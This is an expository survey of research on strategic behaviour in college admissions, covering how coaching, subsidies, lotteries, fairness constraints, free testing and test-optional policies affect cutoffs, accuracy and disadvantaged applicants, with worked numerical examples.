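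Sahoo and Wager (2022), in *Policy Learning with Competing Agents*, study this process with applicants who differ in both their starting scores and their costs. They object that Liu and colleagues make a very strong assumption in treating applicants as equally able to change their scores, since richer students can more easily buy tutoring. They prove that the cutoff has a single stable level if luck affects scores enough, and that it converges to that level from year to year if luck affects scores somewhat more. Luck helps because an applicant unsure of her score reacts less abruptly to a small change in the cutoff.

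When a college changes the weights it gives grades and test scores, applicants respond, and their combined response moves the cutoff. A college that wants better weights has to account for both effects, which Sahoo and Wager estimate by experiment. The college tells each applicant slightly different weights, along with a small random bonus or penalty on her score, and measures how the results vary with these differences. It then adjusts the weights in the direction that improves the outcome and repeats the process.

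They tested the method on simulated applicants based on 14,915 American students first surveyed in 1988, with places for 30 percent of them. One goal was to maximise the average months of later college enrolment across all applicants, counting rejected ones as zero. Their method achieved 5.95 months, compared with 5.10 for a method that ignored the moving cutoff and 4.02 for one that ignored strategic behaviour. For predicted academic performance, the three methods were much closer, at 2.77, 2.65 and 2.68.

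Sahoo and Wager assumed that test scores were equally hard for everyone to raise, but that grades were harder for poorer students to raise. The best rule for enrolment put a high weight on grades and favoured richer students, who tended to stay enrolled longer. Each learning step used a million simulated applicants, and a real college would struggle to justify telling applicants different rules, as the method requires.

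### Which earlier conclusions still hold

At any cutoff, A's effective threshold is still at or below B's, so an A applicant gets in whenever a B applicant with the same true score does. Hu and colleagues' finding about the direction of errors is less robust, and in the running example it holds only if the college has places for between 35 and 45 percent of applicants. At 40 percent, every unqualified A applicant who gets in displaces a qualified B applicant. At 20 percent, the cutoff is 95 and the effective thresholds are 75 for A and 85 for B, so the college admits nobody unqualified and turns away qualified applicants from both groups. The gap in admission rates is still 10 percentage points, but the rates fall to 25 percent for A and 15 percent for B, which reduces B's share of the class from 44 percent to 37.5 percent.

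The college can also no longer lower its cutoff to reduce social burden, as Milli and colleagues recommend. If it announced a cutoff of 70, 45 percent of applicants would reach it, so it would have to add places or draw lots. With places fixed, the trade-off is between applicants' welfare and the college's interest, as in Liu and colleagues, rather than between burden and accuracy. B's burden now depends on A's costs as well as its own. When A's reach grows from 20 points to 30, B's social burden rises from 0.28 to 0.50 and the social gap from 0.14 to 0.33.

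When places are limited, the college no longer has to know how much it costs applicants to raise their scores by a point, because ranking them automatically corrects for coaching. But if that cost differs between groups, the ranking corrects only for the average amount by which applicants can raise their scores, which is too little for group A and too much for group B.

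## Subsidies for disadvantaged applicants

Group B is at a disadvantage because points cost it more, so the obvious remedy is to make them cheaper. Suppose the college in the running example has no limit on places, keeps its cutoff at 80 and pays half of every B applicant's coaching bill. A point then costs both groups 0.05, so both can add 20 points. The college now admits the B applicants with true scores between 60 and 70 whom it used to reject, and it makes no errors. B's average net gain (the admission rate minus what the group spends) rises from 0.25 to 0.30, the same as A's.

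Even with the subsidy, half of the qualified applicants in each group have to buy points, including some in B who used to give up. Total spending on coaching per member of B rises from 0.05 to 0.20, of which the families and the college each pay half. In the basic model, applicants learn nothing from this coaching.

### How a subsidy can harm the applicants it is meant for

B gained in this example because the cutoff stayed at 80. Hu and colleagues let the college choose the cutoff and the subsidy together. Under a *proportional subsidy*, the college pays a share 1 − β of each B applicant's bill, so raising a score from x to y costs her

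β[c_B(y) − c_B(x)]

The college picks the cutoff and β that make this total as small as possible:

C_FP × (wrong admissions) + C_FN × (wrong rejections) + λ × (subsidy bill)

C_FP and C_FN are the penalties for false positives and false negatives, and λ reflects how much weight the college gives to the money it spends. The total does not include what applicants spend.

Without a subsidy, a college that considers wrong rejections worse than wrong admissions sets its cutoff at 70. This rejects no qualified applicants but wrongly admits A applicants with true scores from 50 to 60. If the college pays a third of B applicants' costs of raising their scores, each point costs them about 0.067 instead of 0.10, and they can raise their scores by up to 15 points instead of 10. The college can then raise its cutoff to 75 without rejecting any qualified B applicant.

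Group A applicants with true scores between 50 and 55 lose their places, and those between 55 and 75 pay up to 0.25 more. Group B's effective threshold is still 60, so the subsidy admits no additional B applicants. Every B applicant with a true score between 60 and 75 also pays more. An applicant at 65 used to pay 0.50 to gain five points and now pays 0.67 to gain ten, while an applicant at 70 used to pay nothing and now pays 0.33. No applicant in either group is better off.

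The table shows the results for 1,000 applicants if the college loses 1 for each wrong admission, more than 1 for each wrong rejection, and 1 for each unit of subsidy. The college makes no wrong rejections in any of the three cases.

| | No subsidy | A third of B's bills | Half of B's bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | 70 | 75 | 80 |
| Wrong admissions, all in A | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Subsidy bill | 0 | 19 | 50 |
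| College's total | 50 | 44 | 50 |
| Average net gain, A | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Average net gain, B | 0.35 | 0.325 | 0.30 |

Paying a third is this college's best choice. Paying half would remove the remaining errors, but the subsidy would cost as much as the errors it prevents.

Hu and colleagues prove that such cases exist by constructing one. In their example, each extra point costs less as scores rise, the qualifying score is 40 for A and 30 for B on a scale from 0 to 100, and the college gives equal weight to wrongful admissions and wrongful rejections. Without a subsidy, the college sets the cutoff at 39.8, makes no errors about B, and wrongly admits A applicants with true scores from 27.2 to 40. With a subsidy, it pays 44 percent of B applicants' costs and raises the cutoff to 54.6. It then makes no errors about A but wrongly rejects B applicants with true scores from 30 to 34.8,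 who would have been admitted without the subsidy. An applicant from B with a true score of 35 is admitted either way, but her own payment rises from 0.47 to 0.99. The college's errors fall from 6.4 to 2.4 percent of all applicants.

Their two further examples, with constant prices, are less convincing. In one, the college pays only 0.6 percent of B's bills and raises the cutoff by 0.2 points, so the harm is tiny. In the other, the college aims for equal numbers of the two errors when it can't subsidise, but for the lowest total penalty when it can, so the change of aim may cause some of the harm.

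Hu and colleagues also show that both groups and the college can prefer a world where nobody is able to raise a score. In the running example, a test that nobody could coach for would give each group an average net gain of 0.40 with no errors, which is at least as good for everyone as any column of the table.

### What the harm depends on

The harm comes from the higher cutoff. If the college paid a third of B's bills but had to keep its cutoff at 70, B's average net gain would rise from 0.35 to 0.375 and A's wouldn't change. Hu and colleagues suggest that a conscientious college can avoid the problem by classifying applicants as it did before the subsidy. But at a cutoff of 70, the subsidy would let in unqualified B applicants with true scores from 55 to 60, and errors would rise from 50 to 75 per 1,000 applicants. A college is unlikely to pay for a subsidy that increases its errors. A promise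 to keep the cutoff fixed is much easier to honor at 80, where everyone the subsidy brings in is qualified.

The college could instead offer a *flat subsidy*, which covers each B applicant's bill up to a fixed amount, say 0.50. B's reach is again 15 points and the cutoff again rises to 75. The applicant at 65 now has a bill of 1.00 and pays 0.50, the same amount she paid before. The one at 70 has a bill of 0.50 and pays nothing. Nobody in B is worse off, but the subsidy costs the college 31 per 1,000 applicants, more than the 25 wrong admissions it prevents. Hu and colleagues find that, with other cost functions, even a flat subsidy can lower the average payoff in both groups, though some individuals gain.

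A proportional subsidy does harm because B applicants still pay part of the cost of every extra point the college demands. In the table, B applicants do worse when the college pays half the cost than when it pays a third, so a larger share does not necessarily solve the problem.

The model also assumes that preparation teaches nothing. If every point gained through preparation reflected real learning, the college could leave its cutoff at 60 and make no errors. A subsidy covering a third of group B's preparation costs would then let B applicants who start at 45 or above become qualified, instead of only those who start at 50 or above. B's admission rate would rise from 50 to 55 percent, and those who would have prepared anyway would pay less.

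The results so far assume unlimited places. With places for 40 percent of applicants and no subsidy, competition sets the cutoff at 75. If a subsidy covers a third of what B's families spend on raising scores, competition pushes the cutoff up to 77.5, even though the college hasn't decided to raise it. B's admission rate rises from 35 to 37.5 percent, but its average net gain stays at 0.30 because the families' extra spending equals the value of the new places. The subsidy helps some B applicants and hurts others. An applicant at 65 used to break even and now gains 0.17, while one at 74 pays 0.23 instead of 0.10.

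### Giving every applicant more time

Some applicants lack time more than money. *Screening with Disadvantaged Agents* (Beyhaghi, Camara and colleagues, 2023) models a school that wants skilled students but sees only a test score, which equals skill multiplied by effort. Each student has a budget of effort, which is smaller for some because of a job or childcare. A subsidy adds the same amount to everyone's budget, for example by taking over a chore. An outside body pays for it, and students may spend the extra time on leisure rather than on the test.

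Suppose a student's score is her skill times her effort. Skill is either 1.2 or 2, time limits effort to a budget of either 0.5 or 1, and admission is worth an effort of 1. A skilled student with the small budget can score at most 1.0, while an unskilled student with the large one can reach 1.2, so any cutoff that admits the skilled student also admits the unskilled one. If a subsidy adds 0.15 to every budget, the skilled student can reach 1.3 with an effort of 0.65. The unskilled student would need an effort of 1.08, which is more than admission is worth to her, so a cutoff of 1.3 admits the skilled student but not the unskilled one.

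Beyhaghi and colleagues prove that when students have one of two skill levels, a subsidy of this kind never leaves the school worse off if the school uses its best rule, which may involve a lottery. Extra time mostly helps skilled students whose budgets had limited them. With a large enough subsidy, the school can tell the two types apart perfectly.

This guarantee applies to the school, and applicants may still be worse off. If the cutoff in the example was 1.0 before the subsidy, skilled students needed an effort of 0.50 to get in and now need 0.65. Beyhaghi and colleagues acknowledge that the new rule in their proof may make applicants worse off, as Hu and colleagues found.

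The guarantee doesn't apply to a discount on coaching for everybody. If a subsidy paid a third of every applicant's coaching bill in the running example, A's reach would grow from 20 points to 30 and B's from 10 to 15. The gap between them would widen from 10 points to 15, and the college's lowest achievable error rate would rise from 5 to 7.5 percent.

### Free tests and test centres closer to home

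Much of the help disadvantaged students receive lowers the cost of taking the test or applying, rather than the cost of raising a score. When a free SAT gives a score to a student who would otherwise have none, the college learns something about her and has no inflated score to correct for, so the argument of Hu and colleagues doesn't apply directly.

More students take the SAT when it is offered at or near their school. *How making entrance exams more accessible can increase college attendance* (Bulman, 2015) compared students at the same American high schools in adjacent years, before and after a test centre opened or closed. A new centre raised SAT-taking by about 4 percentage points at the school that hosted it and by 1.4 points at schools within five miles. A closure lowered SAT-taking by about 2.3 points. Roughly 40 percent of the students who took the test because of a new centre went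 on to a four-year college, which raised enrolment by 1.6 points.

Bulman also studied school districts that made the SAT free for all students. The share of students taking it rose by about 31 percentage points, but only about 10 percent of the new test takers went to a four-year college, so enrolment rose by about 3 percentage points. Many of the others may never have wanted to go. Nearly 39 percent of new test takers in the top third by academic aptitude enrolled, compared with less than 4 percent of those in the bottom third.

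In 2007, Michigan began requiring all eleventh-graders in its public schools to take the ACT, at the state's expense. Hyman (2017), in *ACT for All*, found that before the policy, for every ten poor students who scored well enough for college, another five would have too but took neither the ACT nor the SAT. Brookings' *ACT/SAT for all* reports that among students of all incomes, the policy revealed another 230 high scorers for every 1,000 already known.

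Hyman estimated the effect on enrolment by comparing schools that had not been test centres, where the policy changed most, with schools that had. UConn Today's *Free Admissions Tests Help More Poor Students Go to College* reports an increase in enrolment at four-year colleges of 0.6 percentage points overall, 1.0 among poor students and 1.3 at the poorest schools. At about $34 a student, the policy cost roughly $5,700 for each additional student enrolled. The true effect is probably larger, since the policy likely helped students at the comparison schools too. Chalkbeat's *When states pay for the SAT or ACT* reports that a similar study of Maine's SAT requirement found an increase of 2 or 3 points.

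Michigan's testing requirement raised the number of poor students with college-ready scores by nearly 50 percent and the number enrolling at four-year colleges by only 6 percent. That is a good return for a cheap policy, but most of the additional students found to be college-ready still did not enroll at a four-year college.

### Fee waivers and free preparation

The evidence on fee waivers is mixed. Goodman and colleagues found that many students leave a free SAT retake unused, and waivers for college application fees seem to work best when combined with other help. In a study reviewed by Bulman and Cunha, Hoxby and Turner sent able low-income students fee waivers and tailored information about what colleges would really cost them. These students went to better colleges. But when the College Board ran a randomised campaign of brochures and emails for 785,000 low- and middle-income students,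 with fee waivers for some of them, enrolment didn't change.

Personal contact may explain part of the difference between programmes. Another study in the review found no effect from information and financial incentives offered with little personal contact, but a very large effect when student mentors gave intensive help and the programme also paid application fees and a reward for applying.

Free test preparation has the weakest record, mainly because so few students use it, and Brookings doesn't expect wider access to close much of the class gap in enrolment. Pathways to Education, a Canadian programme, gives students far more help, with weekly tutoring, mentoring, a scholarship and frequent advice throughout high school. Bulman and Cunha describe its effects on college enrolment as remarkably large, but because students receive all of this together, it's unclear how much the tutoring contributed.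 Students presumably learn a good deal from years of tutoring, so a college would have less reason to discount their scores than if they had taken a short course in test technique.

### Whether colleges raised their standards

These field studies measure who took a test and who enrolled, but none reports what happened to admission standards. One new test centre wouldn't change a college's cutoff, but a statewide policy might. Suppose a fifth of group B doesn't take the test and the college has places for 40 percent of all applicants. The cutoff is then about 71. If free testing gets that fifth to take the test, the cutoff rises to 75 and B's admission rate rises from 31 to 35 percent. But B applicants with true scores between 61 and 65 who were already taking the test lose their places.

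Hyman's method would not detect such a rise. Students at both kinds of school apply to many of the same colleges, so a higher cutoff would affect both groups and largely cancel out in the comparison. If the new applicants took places from students at the comparison schools, that loss would add to the policy's estimated benefit.

Borghesan (2022), in *The Heterogeneous Effects of Changing SAT Requirements in Admissions*, simulated a model in which students choose how much to study and where to apply, and colleges adjust their standards until they fill a fixed number of places. The model was estimated using data on 9,910 students from a national survey of people who were in tenth grade in 2002. When all students in the simulation have to take the SAT, applications rise by 19 percent. The share of students from families with below-median incomes who attend a four-year college rises from 28.9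 to 30.9 percent, and the share of students from richer families who do so falls by about as much. The share of low-income students who attend elite private colleges stays at 1.0 percent.

Graduation rates in the simulation rise from 68.9 to 70.3 percent because colleges find able students who would not otherwise have applied. So competition for places need not eliminate the benefit to poorer students, although other applicants lose places as a result. But the colleges in the model set different standards by race, which the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling prohibits.

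Students in Borghesan's simulation can study, but they can't raise their scores without learning anything, so the simulation doesn't test the mechanism of Hu and colleagues either. A direct test would need a large coaching subsidy and a record of the cutoffs before and after it.

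## Lotteries and fairness constraints

A college can also change its decision rule without changing applicants' costs. It can admit some applicants by lottery, so that applicants have less reason to spend money on raising their scores, or it can require the rule to produce similar results for advantaged and disadvantaged applicants.

### How a lottery can favour skill over spare time

In the model of Beyhaghi and colleagues, a test score is skill times effort, and each applicant has a hidden budget of effort. A fixed cutoff would be the best rule if everyone had the same budget, but it generally isn't when budgets differ.

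Suppose admission is worth 1 and there are two kinds of applicants. Skilled applicants have a skill of 2 and a budget of 0.3, so they can score at most 0.6. Unskilled applicants have a skill of 1 and a budget of 0.9, so they can score up to 0.9. Unskilled applicants can therefore reach any cutoff that skilled applicants can. At a cutoff of 0.6, a skilled applicant spends 0.3 and an unskilled one spends 0.6, both less than admission is worth.

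If a score of 0.6 wins only a 55 percent chance of a place, a skilled applicant still gains 0.55 − 0.30 = 0.25, but an unskilled one would lose 0.05 and doesn't try. In general, an applicant with skill s needs an effort of q/s to score q. A chance x of admission therefore attracts only people whose skill is at least q/x, and a lower chance raises that minimum. However, the college turns away 45 percent of the skilled applicants after they have done the work.

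Beyhaghi and colleagues also find the best rule for two levels of skill. Under this rule, the chance of admission rises with the score just fast enough to offset an unskilled applicant's effort, with at most one jump. In the example, each extra 0.01 of score adds one percentage point to the chance of admission. The last two rows of the table show rules of this kind.

| Rule | Skilled admitted | Unskilled admitted | Net gain, skilled | Net gain, unskilled |
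|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain place at a score of 0.6 | 100% | 100% | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 55% chance at a score of 0.6 | 55% | 0% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Chance equal to the score | 60% | 0% | 0.30 | 0 |
| Chance rising from 40% to 100% at a score of 0.6 | 100% | 40% | 0.70 | 0.40 |

Under both of these rules, an unskilled applicant gains nothing from effort, and the model assumes that she then makes as little as possible. The rule that starts at 40 percent is better than the rule that offers a certain place, because it admits every skilled applicant and fewer unskilled ones. No applicant is worse off, since the effort that unskilled applicants save is worth as much to them as the chance of admission they lose. If admitting one unskilled student harms the college as much as admitting one skilled student benefits it, this rule is the best of the four when more than half of applicants are skilled.

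All of this depends on the disadvantage being a limit on how much effort an applicant can make. Suppose the skilled applicant could find more time only by giving up wages, so that effort costs her twice as much. Her 0.3 units of effort then cost 0.6, and a 55 percent chance of admission deters her too. A lottery can help applicants who run out of time or money, but it may discourage those for whom each point costs more.

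Beyhaghi and colleagues argue that their rule is also fair, since more skilled applicants deserve better chances. In their formal result, however, they measure fairness by the college's own objective, so the result shows only that the rule is best for the college.

### A lottery that makes coaching pointless

Braverman and Garg use lotteries to prevent manipulation. They define the *efficiency* of a rule as the share of correct decisions minus what qualified applicants spend. For a broad class of costs, including those of a single group in the running example, they prove that some rule with the highest possible efficiency gives nobody a reason to manipulate. The proof takes any rule and replaces each applicant's chance of admission with the net gain she could have had under the original rule, so an extra point never raises her chance by more than the point costs.

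In the running example, suppose the chance of admission is zero up to a score of 50, rises by 5 percentage points with each further point, and reaches 100 percent at 70. An extra point is then worth at most 0.05, which equals A's cost per point and is half of B's, so nobody raises their score.

| | Fixed cutoff of 75 | Lottery between 50 and 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors (share of all applicants) | 5% | 5% |
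| Admission rate, A / B | 45% / 35% | 40% / 40% |
| Average spending, A / B | 0.10 / 0.05 | 0 / 0 |
| Average net gain, A / B | 0.35 / 0.30 | 0.40 / 0.40 |

The lottery fills the same number of places with the same number of errors, and it removes the spending and the gap between the groups. But a qualified applicant with a score of 62 now has a 40 percent chance of rejection, whichever group she belongs to.

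The college also has to know how many points A applicants can add to their scores. If they can add 30 when the college assumes 20, every A applicant with a true score between 40 and 70 will add enough points to reach 70. Errors then rise to 12.5 percent of all applicants, compared with 10 percent at a fixed cutoff of 75.

Braverman and Garg's theorem applies only when applicants' spending counts at least as much as errors. If a college cares only about errors and everyone faces the same cost, a fixed cutoff usually does better than a lottery, except when the test's scale is too short. Suppose applicants qualify at 90 and a point costs everyone 0.05. The college would need a cutoff of 110, but the test stops at 100. A cutoff of 100 wrongly admits everyone between 80 and 90, a tenth of all applicants. A lottery in which the chance of admission rises from zero at 80 to one at 100 halves the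 errors.

### Keeping the promise, and adding noise instead

If a lottery stops applicants from manipulating their scores, the college has a reason to abandon it. The college then sees true scores and could eliminate its errors by admitting everyone at 60 or above. Braverman and Garg prove that a college has this incentive under any lottery that is more accurate than the best fixed cutoff.

Competition between colleges makes the promise harder to keep, because each college has little influence on how applicants behave. The colleges would also have to coordinate their odds. If two colleges used the lottery above and applicants sent the same score to both, an extra point near 50 would raise the chance of getting into at least one by almost 10 percentage points, and A applicants would again have a reason to raise their scores.

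Braverman and Garg therefore suggest making the scores themselves noisier, for example by restricting what the college may see. Suppose luck moves every score up or down by as much as 10 points, with all amounts equally likely, and the college uses a fixed cutoff of 60. An applicant's chance of clearing it rises from zero at a true score of 50 to 100% at 70, as in the lottery. But the college now has no reason to change its rule, since half of the applicants who have a noisy score of exactly 60 are qualified and it can't tell which half.

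In one example with two equally qualified groups, adding suitable noise makes the college's decisions equally accurate for both. For some costs of raising a score, it also makes them more accurate overall.

Noise has a serious drawback if applicants can retake the test. An applicant with a true score of 60 has a 50 percent chance of clearing the cutoff with one attempt and a 75 percent chance with two. If only A can afford a second attempt, the noise brings back the advantage it was supposed to remove.

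### Near-identical applicants

Lotteries can also be defended as fair to individuals. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* requires that if two applicants are similar, their chances of admission differ by no more than a constant times the distance between them. It limits the difference in their expected costs in the same way.

No fixed cutoff passes this test once applicants respond. At a cutoff of 75, an A applicant with a true score of 55 raises it to 75 at a cost of 1 and gets in. An A applicant with a true score of 54.9 incurs no cost, and the college rejects her. Both the outcome and the cost jump at the effective threshold of 55. There is no jump at the published cutoff, because applicants with true scores just below 75 get in, as do those just above it.

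The paper's remedy is to draw the cutoff at random, so that no narrow range of cutoffs is too likely. If the college draws it evenly from 70 to 80, an A applicant's chance of admission rises by 10 percentage points for each additional score point between 50 and 60. But applicants in this model respond after the draw, so they still pay for coaching. Average admission rates stay at 45 percent for A and 35 percent for B.

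Randomising reduced accuracy much more on one of the paper's two datasets than on the other. The paper's measure of unfairness is the largest difference in outcome per unit of distance between two people. Its measure of accuracy is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. On simulated borrowers based on American credit scores, randomising cut unfairness from 4.42 to 0.10, while the F1 score fell only from 0.986 to 0.975. On 18,692 law school records, used to predict who would pass the bar exam, unfairness fell from 3.16 to 0.56 and the F1 score from 0.680 to 0.587. The racial gap in recall on the law school records widened from 35 to 43 percentage points, though it narrowed to 31 with a more even spread of cutoffs.

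One objection to lotteries is that two identical applicants can get different decisions. Braverman and Garg note that the law may forbid this in some settings. Applicants may also find it harder to accept being rejected by a lottery than by a score, even if they had the same chance as everyone else.

Luck on the day of the test already decides many cases near a fixed cutoff, and an open draw only makes this luck visible. In the pending Supreme Court case about Maryland's middle-school lottery, the parents object to the scores needed to enter, not to the draw. Chance seems easiest to defend among applicants whom the test can hardly tell apart. If the test is precise, the lottery for scores between 50 and 70 also includes applicants whom it can easily tell apart.

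### When a fairer rule becomes less fair

Instead of using chance, a college can require its rule to meet a statistical standard. *Equal admission rates*, or demographic parity, means that the college admits the same share of each group. *Equal recall*, or equal opportunity, means that it admits the same share of the qualified applicants in each group. Estornell, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Unfairness Despite Awareness*, study a rule that maximises

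(1 − α) × accuracy − α × gap between the groups

where α is the weight on fairness. The college may use group membership while it designs the rule but not when it decides on an applicant, so both groups face the same cutoff. It also designs the rule for true scores and doesn't anticipate manipulation.

Such a rule can end up less fair than one designed for accuracy alone, even if raising a score by a point is equally hard for everyone. Suppose for the moment that the two groups are the same size but differ in their true scores, which are spread evenly from 40 to 100 in A and from 0 to 100 in B. Applicants qualify at 60, so the most accurate cutoff is 60. The college raises the cutoff to 70 to narrow the gap in admission rates to 20 percentage points. Applicants then find out that they can each add 30 points to their scores.

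| | Cutoff 60 (most accurate) | Cutoff 70 (fairer) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in admission rates on true scores | 27 points | 20 points |
| Effective threshold after manipulation | 30 | 40 |
| Gap in admission rates after manipulation | 30 points | 40 points |
| Errors after manipulation (share of all applicants) | 32% | 27% |

The gap is widest at an effective threshold of 40, where everyone in A gets in and 40 percent of B doesn't. Manipulation lowers the fairer rule's effective threshold to exactly 40. It lowers the other rule's threshold further, which narrows the gap because all of A is already admitted and only B can gain. The fairer rule is now also more accurate, because its higher cutoff lets in fewer unqualified applicants.

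Estornell and colleagues prove that for a single score, this reversal happens over some range of budgets if and only if the fairer rule has the higher cutoff. The proof assumes that the chance of being qualified and the chance of belonging to the advantaged group each cross a certain level only once as scores rise. A college is likely to choose a higher cutoff when the advantaged group is overrepresented just above the most accurate cutoff, since rejecting those applicants narrows the gap with little loss of accuracy. If the college instead narrows the gap by lowering its cutoff, the theorem implies no reversal.

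They looked for reversals in data on law students, reoffending and crime in local communities. When they used one feature at a time, the fairer rule had the higher cutoff in all but one of the cases they display for law students and reoffending. In the exception, the gap was negligible at any cutoff. They then used all the ordered features together, with three types of classifier and two methods of fair training. Reversals were common in the law school and community data for every combination of classifier, training method and fairness measure, but infrequent in the reoffending data.

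The responses in these tests are simulated, and the results depend heavily on the size of the budget. In the example above, the reversal begins only when applicants can add more than 24 points, about ten times what ordinary coaching seems to achieve. A college that knew about the 30-point gain could also raise both cutoffs by 30 and restore the original comparison. Reversal is therefore mainly a danger for a college that checks fairness on old data and ignores how applicants will respond.

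### Constraints as incentives

Fairness constraints also change how many people manipulate. Zhang, Khalili and colleagues, in *Fairness Interventions as (Dis)Incentives for Strategic Manipulation*, model an unqualified student who can pay a qualified person to sit the exam for her. Her gain is the difference between the qualified person's chance of passing and her own. It is small when the cutoff is very low, because she would probably pass anyway, and when the cutoff is very high, because even the qualified person would probably fail.

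Suppose scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 15, centered at 70 for qualified students and 40 for unqualified students, and the cost of an impostor is spread evenly across students from 0 to the full value of admission. At a cutoff of 75, 36 percent of unqualified students cheat. The share rises to 58 percent at 65 and peaks at 68 percent at 55, then falls to 58 percent at 45 and 36 percent at 35. A fairness constraint therefore increases cheating if it lowers B's cutoff from 75 to 65, but reduces cheating if it lowers the cutoff from 45 to 35.

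Here the college may set a separate cutoff for each group. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fairness constraint can raise cheating in both groups, lower it in both, or raise it in one and lower it in the other. The result depends on how many people in each group are qualified, how large the groups are and the cost of cheating. In simulations based on credit scores, the two fairness standards sometimes had opposite effects on the same pair of groups.

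Zhang and colleagues also find that a fairness constraint can benefit an institution that fails to anticipate manipulation. In one simulation with white and Asian borrowers, requiring equal recall raised the lender's payoff from the Asian group from 0.181 to 0.201 and left its payoff from the white group almost unchanged. They had no data on the costs of cheating, so these simulations use assumed values.

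A lower cutoff for B has another disadvantage if applicants can improve their qualifications as well as manipulate their scores. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* considers a constraint that raises A's cutoff and lowers B's. Under its assumptions, a stricter cutoff leads more people to improve, so the constraint strengthens A's incentive to improve and weakens B's. It also leads more unqualified B applicants to manipulate their scores.

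In the earlier example of this model, B applicants between 68 and 76 improve when the cutoff is 80. If a constraint lowers the cutoff to 70, those of them at 70 or above get in as they are, and those between 68 and 70 manipulate. Applicants between 58 and 66 now improve instead, so total improvement in B falls only if fewer unqualified applicants start in that range than between 68 and 76.

The paper's simulations on credit scores suggest that anticipating these responses matters more than the fairness constraint. Either fairness standard reduced improvement among Black borrowers when the lender ignored the responses. A lender that anticipated them could meet the same standard with a much smaller cut in the cutoff for Black borrowers, and more of these borrowers became qualified than when the lender ignored responses.

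### Limiting the cost gap directly

A rule can satisfy both standards on true scores and still burden B more. In the running example, 25 percent of each group and 62.5 percent of each group's qualified applicants clear a cutoff of 75 unaided. An audit of unmanipulated scores would find no violation of either standard, even though B's social burden is twice A's.

Keswani and Celis propose training the classifier with a limit on the cost gap between groups as well as the usual fairness constraint. In their tests on credit scores and on the Adult income data, this lowered manipulation costs for the minority group. In the running example, a college that kept A's cutoff at 75 could equalise the burden by setting a separate cutoff of about 70.6 for B. Admission rates would still differ, at 45 percent for A and 39 percent for B.

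This remedy conflicts with the concern about improvement, because it lowers the cutoff for the group that might otherwise study more. Whether the savings or the lost improvement matters more depends on what applicants do to reach a cutoff. A lower cutoff saves B money with little loss of learning if applicants mostly buy test technique, but it could remove a reason to learn if they mostly reach the cutoff by learning.

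### What applicants believe about the rule

All of these models assume applicants know the cutoff they face. Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Fairness Awareness*, ask whether a decision-maker should reveal its fairness constraint. They argue that revealing it can lead to the reversal Estornell and colleagues describe. In their model, hiding it leads to more rejections of qualified people and higher manipulation costs, because applicants aim at the wrong target.

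Their compromise is to publish a list of possible constraints without revealing which one applies. Applicants start with a belief about how likely each constraint is and revise it after every decision. Suppose an applicant considers four constraints equally likely, at 25 percent each, and one of them is equal admission rates. The college then accepts her. If her chance of acceptance was 80 percent under equal admission rates and 40 percent under each of the others, Bayesian updating raises her belief in equal admission rates to 40 percent.

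Lv and colleagues simulated up to 40 rounds of this on data about credit, income, diabetes and fraud. They report a smaller gap between groups than with a public constraint, and more qualified people accepted than with a hidden one. But they also prove that applicants' beliefs converge on the true constraint, so applicants eventually know as much as if the decision-maker had announced it. In one set of tests, the gap in acceptance rates grew from 0.170 after five rounds to 0.188 after 40, while their measure of qualified people accepted rose from 0.545 to 0.573.

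A college applicant gets one or two decisions from the same college, not 40, so she would learn mostly from other people's results. Families with experienced counsellors would probably learn faster, which would give A another advantage. If the college publishes its cutoffs, hiding the reason for them doesn't change what an applicant should do.

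## Dropping the test or making it optional

A college can also remove the reason to buy coaching by ignoring the test. Suppose the college in the running example has places for 40 percent of applicants and knows only their scores. Without the test, it has to fill its places by lottery. Nobody pays to raise a score, and the average net gain is 0.40 in both groups, compared with 0.35 for A and 0.30 for B when competition sets the cutoff at 75.

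But qualified B applicants do much worse under a lottery. A cutoff of 75 admits 87.5 percent of them, and they spend 0.125 on average. A lottery admits only 40 percent, so their average net gain falls from 0.75 to 0.40. In group B, only the unqualified applicants benefit from the change.

Real colleges also have grades, essays and recommendations, so they lose less by dropping a test. How much less depends on what else is in the application and on how many people the test keeps from applying.

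### Information and access

Garg, Li and Monachou (2026) model both effects in *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access*. Skill follows the same bell curve in each group, with variance σ². Every part of the application equals skill plus noise, and the *precision* of a part is 1 divided by the variance of its noise. A college that requires the test loses all applicants who can't take it. It estimates the skill of the remaining applicants as well as the data allow, corrects for any average bias against a group, and admits those with the highest estimates.

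The variance of the estimates in group g is

s_g² = σ² × P_g ÷ (1/σ² + P_g)

where P_g is the total precision of everything the college looks at. If B's files contain little information, P_B is small and the college places almost everyone in B near the average. Few of them then have an estimate high enough for a selective college, although B is as skilled as A and the college isn't biased against it.

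Suppose skill has a variance of 1, the groups are the same size, and the college can admit a fifth of all applicants. Grades have a precision of 2 for A and 1 for B, perhaps because the college knows A's schools better. The test has a precision of 0.5 for both groups, and everyone in A can take it.

| Policy | B's share of the class | Average skill of admitted students (standard deviations above the mean) |
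|---|---|---|
| Test required, all of B can take it | 47.4% | 1.13 |
| Test required, 80% of B can take it | 42.2% | 1.09 |
| Test required, 50% of B can take it | 31.8% | 1.01 |
| No test | 45.8% | 1.07 |

Garg and colleagues prove that, with everything else fixed, dropping the test raises B's share exactly when the proportion of B with access to the test is below some threshold. In this example, if A gets the same number of places under both policies, 18.3 percent of B would get in without the test, and 19.7 percent of B's test takers would get in with it. The threshold is therefore 18.3 ÷ 19.7, or 93 percent, because both policies admit the same number from B when that proportion can take the test.

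In this example, dropping the test raises both B's share and average skill when access is below about 70 percent. Between 70 and 93 percent, it raises B's share but lowers average skill, and above 93 percent it lowers both.

If everyone can take the test, dropping it always lowers the average skill of the students admitted from each group. B's share then rises only if s_A²/s_B² falls, which happens only if the test had widened the gap in how well the college can judge the two groups. In the example, the ratio rises from 1.19 to 1.33 because the test partly made up for the weakness of B's grades.

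### When applicants choose whether to take the test

So far, access to the test in B has been random. Garg and colleagues also consider a version in which each applicant knows the rest of her file and takes the test only if her chance of admission, times the value of a place, exceeds the cost of the test. Most of those who skip the test in this version had little chance of admission, so the college loses fewer good applicants than when access is random.

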